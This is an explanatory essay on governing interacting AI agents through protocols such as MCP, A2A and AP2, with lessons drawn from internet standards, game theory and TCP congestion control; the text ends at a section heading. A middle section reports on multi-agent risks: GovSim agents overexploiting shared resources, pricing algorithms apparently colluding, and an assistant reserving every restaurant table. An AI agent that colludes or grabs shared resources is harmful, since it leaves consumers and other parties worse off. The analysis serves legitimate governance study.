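# Engineers, lawmakers and the governance of interacting AI agents: lessons from internet standards

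## What are interacting AI agents, and who makes the rules for them?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling software tools or messaging other agents. A chatbot that recommends a hotel only produces text, but the same model becomes an agent when it is connected to a booking system and a payment card, because its output then changes something outside the conversation. Agents interact when the actions of one affect another, and different companies often run them. Huawei's built-in phone assistant can already hand long jobs to agents inside other companies' apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

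Programs from different makers can work together only if the makers have agreed on a common format. A protocol is a shared set of rules for the format and order of messages between systems. A standard is a specification that many parties follow, whether a formal body approved it or wide use established it. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) points out that the line between the two is blurry, since a protocol often becomes a standard because enough people adopt it. An institution is an organization or set of rules that can decide disputes, assign duties or impose penalties, such as a court, a regulator or an arbitration scheme. Engineers are good at writing protocols, but it is harder to say how much of an institution's work a protocol can do, as the example of a plane ticket will show.

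### Booking a trip

Suppose Alice tells her personal agent to get her to Los Angeles next Friday for under $400. The model behind the agent reads her request and a description of the tools it can use. At each turn, it asks her a question, looks up information or prepares an action that needs her approval.

Alice's agent starts by looking up flights using the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and it is now the most widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools. A company that wants agents to use its flight search runs an MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools. Alice's agent sends the server a short structured message with the kind of request (a tool call), the name of the tool (search) and the arguments (the cities and the date), and the server sends back the result. Without a common format, each pairing of agent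 and tool might need its own connecting code.

A tool sometimes needs an answer from the user halfway through a call. In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, the server then returns a request for input, and the agent's software repeats the original call with the answer attached (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). The database company Supabase wants to use this to have users confirm before a query deletes data.

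The airline, however, has its own agent, which runs on its own model and works for the airline. Alice's agent reaches it through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025 for messages between agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. The airline publishes an *agent card*, a file at a fixed web address that lists what its agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Alice's agent reads the card and sends a *message*. The airline's agent then opens a *task*, which has a number and a state. The state goes from "submitted" to "working", and perhaps to "input required" if the airline's agent needs to know whether Alice wants an aisle seat. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and if it succeeds, it produces an *artifact*, in this case the ticket. Alice's agent sees the card, the task number and the changes of state,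 but not the model, memory or tools of the airline's agent. The airline's agent is quite possibly calling MCP servers too.

Alice can limit what her agent is allowed to do by logging in to the airline and granting it permission, say, to look up her trips but not to change them. In *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Rosenberg and Jennings (2025) add a safeguard for any step that creates, changes or deletes something. Ordinary program code, running outside the model, should show the user the details and ask for confirmation. In their example, a user asks about a flight to New York and is told about a flight to York. This mistake is merely annoying when the agent is answering a question, but it costs the user money if the agent buys the ticket.

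Another protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), handles payment. It is an extension of A2A that Google announced in September 2025. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two digitally signed records, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what Alice is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate authorises the charge and goes to the companies that process it. If Alice is at her screen, she signs for the final purchase. If she is away, the agent buys when it finds a match for conditions she approved earlier, after it restated its understanding of her request.

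Suppose Alice meant the 14th when she said "next Friday," but the agent took it to mean the 7th. It repeated that date back to her, and she tapped "approve" at midnight without noticing the error. Every MCP call returned a correct result, the A2A task ended as completed, and the airline sold exactly the ticket in the signed mandate, but someone still lost $380.

Neither MCP nor A2A settles who that somebody is. AP2 goes further. It names the candidates (the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the payment network, the firms in between) and aims to provide "supporting evidence" from which payment networks can work out rules of liability, meaning the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. A signature makes an argument about what Alice approved much shorter, but here it proves both that she agreed to the 7th and that the agent misread her in the first place. Deciding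 which of those facts matters more, and on what rule, takes an institution, whether the card network's dispute procedure or a court.

### The rule makers

Most of the technical rules come from standards bodies, organisations in which people write and agree specifications but usually cannot compel anyone to use them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains most of the core internet protocols. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web, including the style language that controls how pages look. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry-funded body within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit host of many open-source projects, hosts MCP and A2A. MCP moved there in December 2025, and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A followed in August 2026. By then AAIF had 247 member organisations, according to the Linux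 Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). AP2 has gone to another industry group, the FIDO Alliance, known for its sign-in standards.

Public bodies have also started work on standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has an initiative on AI agent standards, with early work on how to identify agents and control what they may do. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, is drafting its own standards. Unlike the others in this list, legislatures and courts can bind people who never agreed to take part.

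The IETF came to agents relatively late. A side meeting on them at its Montreal gathering drew 125 people in the room and about as many online. The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a blog post from January, then announced a plan to draft a charter for a working group. The post raises questions about how agents find each other, how a user limits what an agent does with her credentials and how humans stay in the loop, but not about liability. IETF engineers have tended to leave matters like liability alone, partly because of the organisation's origins.

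### Rough consensus and running code

The internet began as ARPANET, a US Defense Department project that linked research computers from late 1969. An informal group of graduate students, rather than the officials in charge or the contractors who built the network hardware, wrote the first protocol for communication between those computers. They called their notes Requests for Comments (RFCs) to make clear, as one of them later put it, "that anyone could say anything and that nothing was official". The RFC series, which also includes procedural rules, ethical statements and a fair number of April Fools' jokes, is now the authoritative record of internet standards.

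The students' protocol was designed for a single, uniform network and could not handle the different delays and message sizes of the radio and satellite networks the department began building. Two new protocols solved this in 1981: the Internet Protocol (IP), which addresses and routes packets of data, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which makes sure the data arrives complete and in order. ARPANET permanently switched off the old protocol on 1 January 1983. The IETF grew out of the same community in January 1986, and within two years it was open to anyone who wanted to take part.

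At a meeting in 1992, the engineer David Clark summed up how the group worked by saying that it rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". "Running code" means that a design that works in practice beats one that looks good on paper. "Rough consensus" is harder to explain, and *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) is a whole RFC devoted to it.

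Resnick imagines a working group choosing between format A and format B. When the chair asks whether everyone is happy with A, several people object, and even more object to B. The group seems deadlocked because the chair asked the wrong question. The chair should have asked whether anybody *cannot live with* A, and why. If an objector points to a real technical fault, the group should fix it. If the group has honestly examined the objection and has good reasons to go ahead anyway, the chair can declare rough consensus, and the objector can appeal. Resnick argues that rough consensus doesn't depend on numbers alone, so a hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of it if nobody has answered the five. To get a sense of the room, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal. Voting would be impractical in any case, because the IETF has no members and so no way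 to say who gets a vote.

Governments have no formal role in the IETF, which has no national delegations, treaty obligations or reserved seats. Government employees may take part as individuals, as may the many engineers whose companies pay them to participate full-time. OSI, a rival set of protocols developed by formal international bodies, lost to TCP/IP despite strong official backing. The IETF cannot force anyone to use what it publishes, and people use it because they want to connect to everyone else who does.

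The method suits a question like A or B, where the people in the room all want an answer and will live with it. It is less useful to Alice, who was not in the room and does not want the same answer as the airline.

### Three ways for agents to fail together

The problem with Alice's ticket arose because one agent misread one person. Other failures arise only when agents interact, even if each agent works as its owner intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate.

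Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same thing and still fail to bring it about. One experiment trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different rules for making way for an emergency vehicle. One copy learned the American rule (pull over to the right) and the other the Indian rule (pull over to the left). Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment shows that two rules can each work well on their own and fail when combined. It can't be used to estimate how often real agents will miscoordinate, because the model is several generations old and the experimenters deliberately gave the agents conflicting rules.

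Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any case where agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. One example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. They also cite measurements from GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of AI agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gained by taking a little more, but the resource collapsed if they all did. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource going in only 54% of cases. Today's models may do better, but each agent would still have an incentive to take more.

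In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that set prices automatically, using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. Profit margins then rose by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets where a station had any competitor. Of the three cases, only this one comes from outside the laboratory, but the programs were much simpler than current AI agents. The evidence for collusion is also indirect, because the researchers inferred it from the margins.

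Better models should help with miscoordination, because agents that communicate well can tell each other which side of the road they are pulling over to. Hammond and colleagues do not expect better models to help as much with conflict and collusion. In those cases the agents' own goals are at odds with the result everyone else wants, and more capable agents may pursue those goals more effectively.

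### How far the comparison with the internet holds

Agent protocols resemble internet protocols and can also run on top of them. An MCP call, for example, can travel inside an ordinary web request. Rosenberg and Jennings suggest that protocols between agents could become the next layer of the stack.

Bucknall and colleagues find two deeper similarities. Both families of protocols meet a need for interoperability. TCP/IP let computers of different makes exchange data, and MCP lets an agent call any number of tools in one format. Both also show network effects, meaning a protocol becomes more useful to each user as more users adopt it. An airline has good reason to support MCP if most agents use it, and agent makers have good reason to support it if most airlines do. OpenAI, Anthropic's direct competitor, adopted MCP within about four months of its release. By July 2026 the main software kits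 for MCP were nearing half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Network effects also make a popular protocol very hard to change later.

There are also real differences between the early internet and agent protocols. Public money, mostly from the Defense Department, paid for the early internet, and its first users were a closed group of academics. Private companies have paid for nearly all the agent protocols in use, and they may see them as commercial assets. The things being connected differ too. Bucknall and colleagues note that people's susceptibility to scams stays fairly constant from year to year, while the models inside agents change every few months. An update can remove a weakness or introduce one, so the designers of an agent protocol cannot be sure what kind of agents it will connect.

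MCP has also grown quickly. By February 2026, some 15 months after its release, one count had found more than 70,000 possible MCP servers. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. The comparison somewhat overstates MCP's growth, because a host in the 1970s was an expensive computer and an MCP server is a small program that runs on existing machines and networks. Even so, the IETF's founders had years to work out their procedures while the network was small and many of its users knew each other. MCP first moved to an organization outside Anthropic in December 2025, two months before that count.

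## Which problems can a protocol solve without a law behind it?

A protocol that nobody has to follow can still spread to nearly everyone, as the core internet protocols did, or it can sit unused for years. Quality explains some of the difference, and much of the rest depends on what a company loses by ignoring the protocol while others follow it. Political scientists studied this problem in the 1980s for sovereign states, which also have no authority above them, and their conclusions apply fairly well to networks and AI agents.

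### Formats and filters

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, asked why self-interested states would ever set up joint rules, and described two situations in which deciding separately can leave them worse off. One is a coordination problem: everyone gains by following the same rule, and nobody gains by departing from it. The other is an enforcement problem, in which everyone gains if all comply but each party gains by not complying. (Stein's own names, "dilemmas of common aversions" and "dilemmas of common interests", are easy to mix up.)

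Choosing a message format is a coordination problem. Suppose the company behind Alice's agent and the airline must each pick format A or B. The agent company has written code for A, and the airline for B. The payoffs below are invented, with the agent company's gain first and the airline's second.

| | Airline uses A | Airline uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent company uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent company uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

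If both use A, the airline gets 2, less than the 3 it would get if both used B. But if it switches alone, the two programs stop understanding each other and it gets nothing. The rule is therefore self-enforcing in Stein's strict sense, which requires the loss to be immediate and to come from the party's own departure, not from later punishment by others. Nobody needs to watch the airline, because a mismatch shows up the first time a message fails.

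Agreeing on A in the first place may be harder. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is easy because drivers hardly care which it is, as long as everyone picks the same one. At a crossroads, both drivers want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. In *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), which reprints the article, Stein compares a rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens with a rule that the car on the right goes first. Either rule prevents crashes, but the first always favors the Cadillac, and Stein calls it "coordination for the powerful". A driver or company that dislikes such a rule has no reason to break it in secret. A company will instead announce its own format as publicly as it can and hope that others switch to it.

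Filtering forged traffic is an enforcement problem. Every packet carries a source address, and the sender can write in a false one. Attackers do this to hide, or to make other people's computers flood a victim with replies. A network can check outgoing packets and drop any with a source address that doesn't belong there, but the check costs money and mostly protects other networks. In this table, filtering costs a network 3 and is worth 5 to the other network.

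| | Network 2 filters | Network 2 does not filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Network 1 filters** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **Network 1 does not filter** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Network 1 gains 3 by not filtering, whatever network 2 does: it gets 5 instead of 2 if network 2 filters, and 0 instead of −3 if network 2 doesn't. Network 2 faces the same choice, so neither filters and both get 0, although both would get 2 if they both filtered. Game theorists call this the prisoners' dilemma. A clearer specification for the filter would change these payoffs only if it made filtering much cheaper. Stein, whose examples include overfishing and arms control, points out that agreements to solve such problems must define cheating and give each party a way to detect it. The International Coffee Agreement, which divided a market among countries, had extensive provisions for both.

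Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, apply the distinction to standards. They start from externalities, which are costs or benefits that one party's choice creates for others. The parties face a coordination problem when the externality is a network effect, and a prisoners' dilemma when it is a traditional one such as pollution. They use this difference to help explain why private bodies handle some standards and governments others, and why some standards are national and others global.

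A single protocol can easily contain both problems. For example, the airline's agent card lists what its agent can do. Every airline wants visiting agents to be able to read its card, so airlines will mostly follow a common format without being forced to. But an airline that exaggerates a little on its card may get more visits, while the distrust of cards that agents learn as a result harms all airlines. A2A can require a field for the agent's skills, but that doesn't prevent an airline from filling it with false claims.

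### Ten networks and a fine

The two-network table doesn't show how much worse the problem gets as more networks are involved. Suppose ten networks can each pay 3 to block the forged traffic they send out, and each network that pays gives each of the other nine a benefit of 1. Paying is worthwhile for the group because every 3 spent produces 9 in benefits. If all ten pay, each receives 9 from the others, spends 3 and ends up with 6.

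When *k* of the other nine networks pay, a network gets *k* − 3 by paying and *k* by not paying. It is 3 better off not paying whatever *k* is, so nobody pays, and each network gets 0 instead of the 6 it would get if all ten paid.

A voluntary club helps only a little. If five networks agree to filter and do so, each gets 4 from the other members and spends 3, for a net gain of 1. Every member can see that the five outsiders get 5 each for doing nothing. With only four members, the club just breaks even.

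A fine can change the choice. If a network that doesn't filter has a probability *p* of being caught and fined an amount *F*, it expects to lose *p* × *F*, so filtering is cheaper once *p* × *F* is more than 3. The fine has to exceed 30 if the chance of detection is 10%, but only 5 if the chance is 60%.

A fine of 30 for skipping a check that costs 3 is hard to defend in a legislature, and it may not work. If a small network can pay at most 20 before it goes bankrupt, then at 10% detection it expects to lose at most 2, so it will rationally keep skipping the check. Raising the fine would not change this, because the network still could not pay more than 20. Detection would have to rise above 15% for the expected loss to exceed the cost of the check.

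Mistakes make weak detection even more expensive. Suppose the regulator also fines networks that do filter, wrongly, with probability *q*. Filtering then costs 3 + *q* × *F*, so the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > 3. With *q* at 5%, the fine needed at 10% detection doubles from 30 to 60, while at 60% detection it goes from 5 to about 5.5. (All of this assumes that a network weighs expected losses coolly, which a frightened legal department may not do.)

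Detection here is largely a technical problem, because forged addresses hide the source of the traffic, which the regulator needs to know. Engineers call the remedy attribution, which means linking an action to whoever is responsible for it. For an AI agent, that means identifying both the agent and the person or organisation behind it. If engineers raise the chance of detection from 10% to 60%, a modest fine becomes enough to make networks filter. The law is still necessary, because a network that is traced but faces no penalty still saves 3 by not filtering. In this case, technical fixes and legal rules make each other more effective, although people often discuss them as rivals.

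Parties that interact repeatedly can sustain cooperation without a regulator by withdrawing it from those that don't cooperate. Stein acknowledges experiments and theory in which this works, but doubts that it would work for states, which can cease to exist and often can't risk being exploited even once. Networks are better placed because they exchange traffic constantly and could cut off a network that refuses to filter. But they would first have to identify that network, and monitoring each other is far easier for ten networks than for tens of thousands.

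### Design as a form of regulation

Legal scholars started from law and noticed that it wasn't the only source of rules. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1997) argued that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on everyone who uses a network, and that even a default setting works as a rule for people who never change it. He wanted policymakers to treat these rules as a body of law in their own right, and to study and encourage them.

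Lessig made the idea famous in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. Grimmelmann (2005) summarises the book as arguing that decisions about the internet's technical future are questions of social policy because they will have the force of law. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999), a shorter version, lists four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and what Lessig calls architecture, which online means software and hardware. Law and norms mostly punish people after they act, while architecture constrains them immediately, as a brick wall stops someone from walking through it.

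Lessig's most useful example here combines the two. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell him pornography, but a website in 1999 could not. Lessig imagined a statute with two parts. Browser makers would have to offer a "kids mode" that signals to websites that the user is a minor, and websites that receive the signal would have to block harmful material. Two companies made 90% of browsers, so the government would know which companies had to offer the mode. To check whether websites complied, it could run a program that browses in kids mode and records which sites fail to block it. Lessig was illustrating what was possible, not campaigning for the statute. In terms of the ten networks, the required signal would raise the chance of detection from very low to nearly certain, so a moderate penalty would be enough.

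Some scholars have predicted that code will displace law. Ződi and Bódig (2025) review their arguments in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* and instead expect a shifting balance between the two. One example in this literature is a satellite-controlled golf cart that cannot leave its designated path, so the driver has no rule to obey or break.

But somebody had to choose that golf cart, and somebody has to choose the filter too. The filter blocks forged packets from customers, but it does nothing to make the network install it. Architecture constrains the people inside it, but getting it built can still be an ordinary enforcement problem. This distinction matters for the dispute over what standards bodies are.

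In *Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators*, Nottingham (2023) argues that organisations like the IETF and W3C are regulators, like a consumer protection agency, except that they regulate by architecture. Adopting their standards is voluntary, but he considers a standard mandatory in practice once everyone else follows it. He adds that regulation by architecture doesn't need monitoring and enforcement.

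Werdmuller, in a short reply to the post, doesn't quite accept this, because standards bodies can't enforce anything. When Microsoft's Internet Explorer dominated the web, a standards body could set a direction, but nobody could make Microsoft follow it. In *There Are No Standards Police* (2024), Nottingham reports that IETF participants use the title as a stock reply to newcomers who expect an RFC to bind people. He adds that for every success like TCP, hundreds of specifications never caught on. He sees an advantage in voluntary adoption, because it tests whether a standard is any good.

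Nottingham's description seems right for message formats. An airline that sends garbled messages harms itself, so nobody has to monitor it. The description seems wrong, or at least incomplete, for filters, because a network can ignore even an excellent filtering specification without its customers noticing.

Internet Explorer shows that even a format may not be self-enforcing when one party is very large. Suppose the first table stays the same except that the agent company is so dominant that it gets 3 from format A whatever the airline does. The company then has no reason to negotiate, and the airline gets nothing unless it follows. They still end up with a common format, but the dominant company has chosen it and the standards body has at most written it down.

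### Conflicts that engineers should not settle

In the cases so far, everyone has agreed on what a good result would look like, even if they wouldn't pay for it, but often people don't agree. *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) starts from the observation that the early internet's designers and users shared a goal and that their successors do not. Music fans want to swap recordings, and the owners of the recordings want to stop them. People want private conversations, and governments want to listen in. David Clark had praised rough consensus and running code ten years earlier, and the 2002 paper is partly about the limits of that method.

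Clark and colleagues call these conflicts tussles, and they don't expect them to end, because each side adapts to the other's last move. When an employer puts up a firewall, for example, the staff find a way around it. They advise engineers to design "a playing field, not the outcome". A design that dictates who wins will break because the losers will work around it, but one that allows different results in different places may survive.

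In practice, this means giving people choices and keeping a contested function separate from everything else. Email offers choice reasonably well, because users can pick their mail server. Domain names fail to keep a contested function separate. A name like the airline's web address helps computers find a machine but is also a trademark, so trademark disputes spill over into the system for finding machines. Separate names for the two purposes might have been less efficient, but Clark and colleagues think the inefficiency can be worth it.

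A problem in a technical system doesn't have to have a technical solution. People suspect their own software of reporting on them to its maker, and the paper suggests that regulation or public opinion may deal with this better than engineers can. Payments already work this way to some extent. People buy from websites they don't trust because a card company limits their loss, to $50 in the paper's example. AP2 seems to follow the same approach when it leaves the payment networks to work out who bears Alice's $380.

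### Technical choices also distribute power

A serious objection to this sorting is that if engineers may settle coordination problems by themselves because such problems are "only technical", they can exercise a great deal of power in doing so. In the format table, format A gives the agent company 3 and the airline 2, while format B reverses this, and neither number has anything to do with engineering merit.

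Clark and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as value-neutral design", and one of their cases shows how a technical decision can quietly benefit one side. Internet providers assign addresses to their customers from their own blocks. This is technically sensible because it keeps the tables that direct traffic short. But it also gives providers a commercial advantage, because a business that changes provider may have to renumber its machines, which is tedious enough that some will stay with a provider they dislike.

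People who take no part in setting a standard may lose more from it than anyone who does. Graz, in *International Standardisation and Corporate Democracy*, writes that standards bodies offer only biased opportunities to take part and sit largely outside democratic institutions. Some groups also ought to fail at solving their shared problem. Stein points out that companies trying to keep prices high face a prisoners' dilemma, because each would gain by undercutting the rest, and that everybody else is better off when they undercut. A protocol that helped pricing agents keep prices high would solve the agents' problem but leave everybody else worse off.

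The objection shows that coordination problems can be harmful, but sorting problems this way still helps with the narrower task of predicting whether a rule will hold once people have chosen it. A self-enforcing rule can be unfair, and self-enforcement then makes matters worse, because anyone who leaves in protest loses the connection to everyone else. So a format that needs no outside enforcement may still need an institution, either at the start to decide who gets a say or later to stop a dominant company from dictating changes.

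### Four questions to ask of any problem

The theory and the objections to it reduce to four practical questions.

1. Does compliance pay for itself? If a party that breaks the rule immediately hurts itself, as with message formats, a published standard may be enough. If it saves money at others' expense, the standard needs something behind it.
2. Can anyone detect a breach, and trace it to someone who can answer for it? Where the answer is no, penalties have to be enormous or don't work at all, and better attribution should probably come before heavier fines.
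3. Is there a gatekeeper, meaning a party such as a browser maker or payment network that can refuse access to those who break the rule? A gatekeeper can act faster than a court and across borders, but it has interests of its own.
4. Do the parties disagree about values, or only about means? Engineers can test which of two designs carries messages faster. They have no test for how much privacy a person should give up so that others can trace her agent.

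One subject can be divided between engineers and lawmakers, as happens with cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store in a visitor's browser. A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the site she is visiting, often an advertiser, and lets that company follow her from site to site. Advertisers profit from this tracking, so a rule against it needs enforcement, and they disagree with the visitor about whether it is acceptable at all. But the browser handles every cookie, so it can recognise third-party ones, and its maker can program it not to store them. Nottingham therefore considers third-party cookies well suited to control by technical standards, and notes that legal rules on them have proved difficult.

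The site a user is visiting can misuse her data too, and the browser can do little about it. She gave the site the data herself, and the site processes it on its own servers, which the browser can't monitor. No intermediary controls what the site does with the data. Nottingham thinks law is much better suited to this problem, if politicians are willing to use it.

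## When have engineers governed interacting machines successfully?

Computers that share a busy line face the same kind of choice as networks that could filter forged traffic. Each one gains by sending data as fast as it can, but the delay falls on everyone. Yet most have limited how fast they send since about 1988, although no law required it. Private parties have also upheld a burdensome rule for years, with much stronger enforcement, for web certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the real site of a bank or an airline.

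### The collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California campus, 400 yards away, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. At that speed, an email of 1,000 characters takes more than three minutes. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson (1988) traced the slowdown to the TCP software on the computers at each end.

TCP splits data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. When packets reach a router faster than the outgoing line can carry them, the router queues them and drops new arrivals once the queue is full. A sender that gets no acknowledgement in time sends the packet again. The TCP specification suggested waiting about twice the average round trip before resending. Jacobson estimated that this worked only when traffic was at or below 30% of the line's capacity. Above that, delays varied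 so much that senders repeated packets that were still waiting in a queue. The copies made the queue longer, which caused more repeats.

His remedy, developed with Mike Karels of Berkeley, started from the principle that a connection running steadily should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. A better timer accounted for variation in delays as well as their average. With "slow start", a new connection began with one packet in transit and added one more for every acknowledgement, which doubled the number each round trip. This was slow only compared with sending everything at once. Congestion avoidance treated a lost packet as a sign of an overloaded line, because damage in transit was rare. The sender halved the number of packets it kept in transit after a loss, and otherwise added one per round trip. Slow start and congestion avoidance each took about three lines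 of code.

Jacobson tested congestion avoidance with four pairs of machines sharing a line that could carry 25 kilobytes per second. Without congestion avoidance, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats. One connection got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5 and the last got 0.5, while repeats took up the rest of the line. With congestion avoidance, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and the four connections together used the whole line. Two got 8 kilobytes per second and two got 4.5, which Jacobson attributed to older software on two of the receiving machines. He had chosen the conditions to cause congestion, but they were not far from common practice at the time.

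### Why halving leads to equal shares

Jacobson admitted that he had copied the add-and-halve rule after hearing Raj Jain, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, present a version of it. Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, worked out why it is fair. In their model, users learn only whether the shared line is overloaded, not how many others are using it or how much they send. They showed that users still approach equal shares if each raises her rate by a fixed amount while the line has room and cuts it by a fixed proportion when it doesn't. Engineers call this additive increase, multiplicative decrease.

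Suppose two flows share a line of capacity 12, and one starts far ahead of the other.

| Step | Flow 1 | Flow 2 | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Both add 1 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 8 |
| Overload, so both halve | 5.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Both add 1, three times | 8.5 | 4.5 | 13 | 4 |
| Overload, so both halve | 4.25 | 2.25 | 6.5 | 2 |

Adding the same amount to both flows doesn't change the gap between them, and halving both flows halves it. The bigger flow shrinks by more each time (5.5 against 1.5 in the first cut), although neither sender has information about which flow is bigger. One more round reduces the gap to 1.

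Other rules don't even out the two flows' rates. If both flows subtracted the same amount after an overload, the gap would stay at 8. If they multiplied their rates both to speed up and to slow down, the first flow would always have five times as much as the second.

Chiu and Jain measured fairness by dividing the square of the flows' total by the number of flows times the sum of their squares. The result is 1 when all flows are equal, and 1/*n* when one of *n* flows takes everything. In the run above, it rises from 0.69 to 0.75 after the first increase and 0.91 after the second group of increases. Halving both flows doesn't change it, because their proportions stay the same.

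The proof assumes that all users get the overload signal and react to it at the same moment. Philip, Seshan and colleagues add in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* that it also assumes every sender is the same distance from its receiver. On the real internet, a sender with a shorter round trip adds its extra packet more often and tends to get a larger share of the capacity. Still, the shares were predictable, and the rule rarely left anyone with nothing.

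### Why selfish senders did not undo it

Part of the remedy brought an immediate benefit to anyone who installed it, even if nobody else had. In one of Jacobson's tests, a connection with the old software got 7 kilobytes per second out of a possible 20, because it wasted the rest resending data. With slow start, it would have averaged 19 over a minute. Halving the sending rate after a loss is different, because it leaves room for other connections that may not slow down in turn. But both changes came in the same Berkeley Unix package, and few people would have taken the trouble to separate them.

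Defaults were also a major reason that senders followed the rule. Philip and colleagues describe how operating systems adopted the rule and its early successors, so that for many years almost every sender behaved the same way. To speed up a file transfer by cheating, a user would have had to rewrite part of her operating system.

The network also penalised some kinds of greed. In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues treated TCP as a game in which every flow adjusts its behaviour to get as much data through as possible. They looked for Nash equilibria, where no flow can do better by changing its behaviour alone. With Reno, an older version of TCP, and simple router queues, the network still ran reasonably efficiently at these equilibria. Reno recovered badly from losing several packets at once, so a sender that overfilled the queue hurt itself.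 Newer versions recover more easily, which helps honest users but also reduces the harm that greedy senders do to themselves. With those versions, the equilibria were very inefficient, so the internet of 2002 was more vulnerable to greedy senders than the earlier internet had been. Akella and colleagues found that a fairly simple change to routers would restore efficiency.

Jacobson had hoped for something similar, and expected future routers to drop most of the packets from any machine that ignored the signal to slow down. But most internet providers still forward packets in the order they arrive, according to Philip and colleagues, so a machine that sends twice as fast as its neighbour gets twice as much of the line's capacity.

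Large companies have a further reason for restraint. Their traffic shares lines with their competitors' traffic, and each company holds back partly so that the others will too. The theory allows for this kind of repeated cooperation.

### What happened when companies wrote their own rules

Those uniform defaults are gone. CUBIC, an algorithm from a 2008 research paper, became the default in Linux and was widely used before anyone submitted it to the IETF. The IETF made it a proposed standard only in 2023. It is still the most common algorithm, according to *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026). In 2016 Google introduced BBR, which estimates the capacity and delay of the line instead of waiting for packet losses. In *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, the IETF's 2025 guidance on judging such proposals, Duke and Fairhurst concede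 that companies do not wait for an RFC before they deploy an algorithm.

Google's early test put one BBR flow against one CUBIC flow, and BBR took 40% of the line's capacity, less than an equal share. Other researchers then put one BBR flow against 16 CUBIC flows, and it still took 40%. Each CUBIC flow got less than 4%, when an equal share would have been almost 6%. The first version of BBR limited how much data it kept in transit, but the limit didn't depend on the number of competing flows.

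Later measurements show that whether BBR takes more than its share depends on its version and on network conditions. In *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that the first version took more than its share where routers had short queues and less where queues were long. The third version, which Google now uses for its own sites, was close to fair with short queues but, like the first, got less than its share against CUBIC with long ones. In *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a wide range of network conditions for bad combinations. The third version did 81% less harm in the conditions where the first had harmed CUBIC most, but there was little improvement on fast lines with long delays.

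BBRv3 still shares capacity unfairly in some cases. Routers can mark packets to warn of congestion before they have to drop any. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues (2024), in *BBRv3 in the public Internet*, saw a single BBRv3 flow take about 99% of a line it shared with five CUBIC flows when this marking was on.

Google revised BBR without being forced to. After researchers published findings about the problem and the press reported them, Google put engineers and research money into fixing it. The IETF also has some leverage, because BBR must share better with CUBIC before it can become a standard, as Ware and colleagues note.

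This kind of pressure doesn't work on a company that wants nothing from the IETF and has little reputation to lose. Philip and colleagues found that the file-sharing service Mega often left competing services less than 10% of an equal share, and Mega had not fixed the problem by the time they wrote. One cause is that Mega opens several connections for a single file. If one service opens nine connections and another opens one, a rule that treats every connection equally gives the first service 90% of the line's capacity.

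Philip and colleagues propose audits in which a company names the worst effect it will accept on others and a deadline for fixing anything worse. For example, it might promise that no common algorithm will get less than 25% of its fair share, and to fix any violation within 180 days. They leave open whether regulators should get involved, since no companies have yet fought over this in public. A regulator would also have to define "fair", which engineers disagree about. Some want equal shares on each crowded line, while others would give less to traffic that crosses many lines and so uses more of the network. Engineers can measure how far an algorithm departs from either definition, but not which definition is right.

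### Certificates and the power to remove

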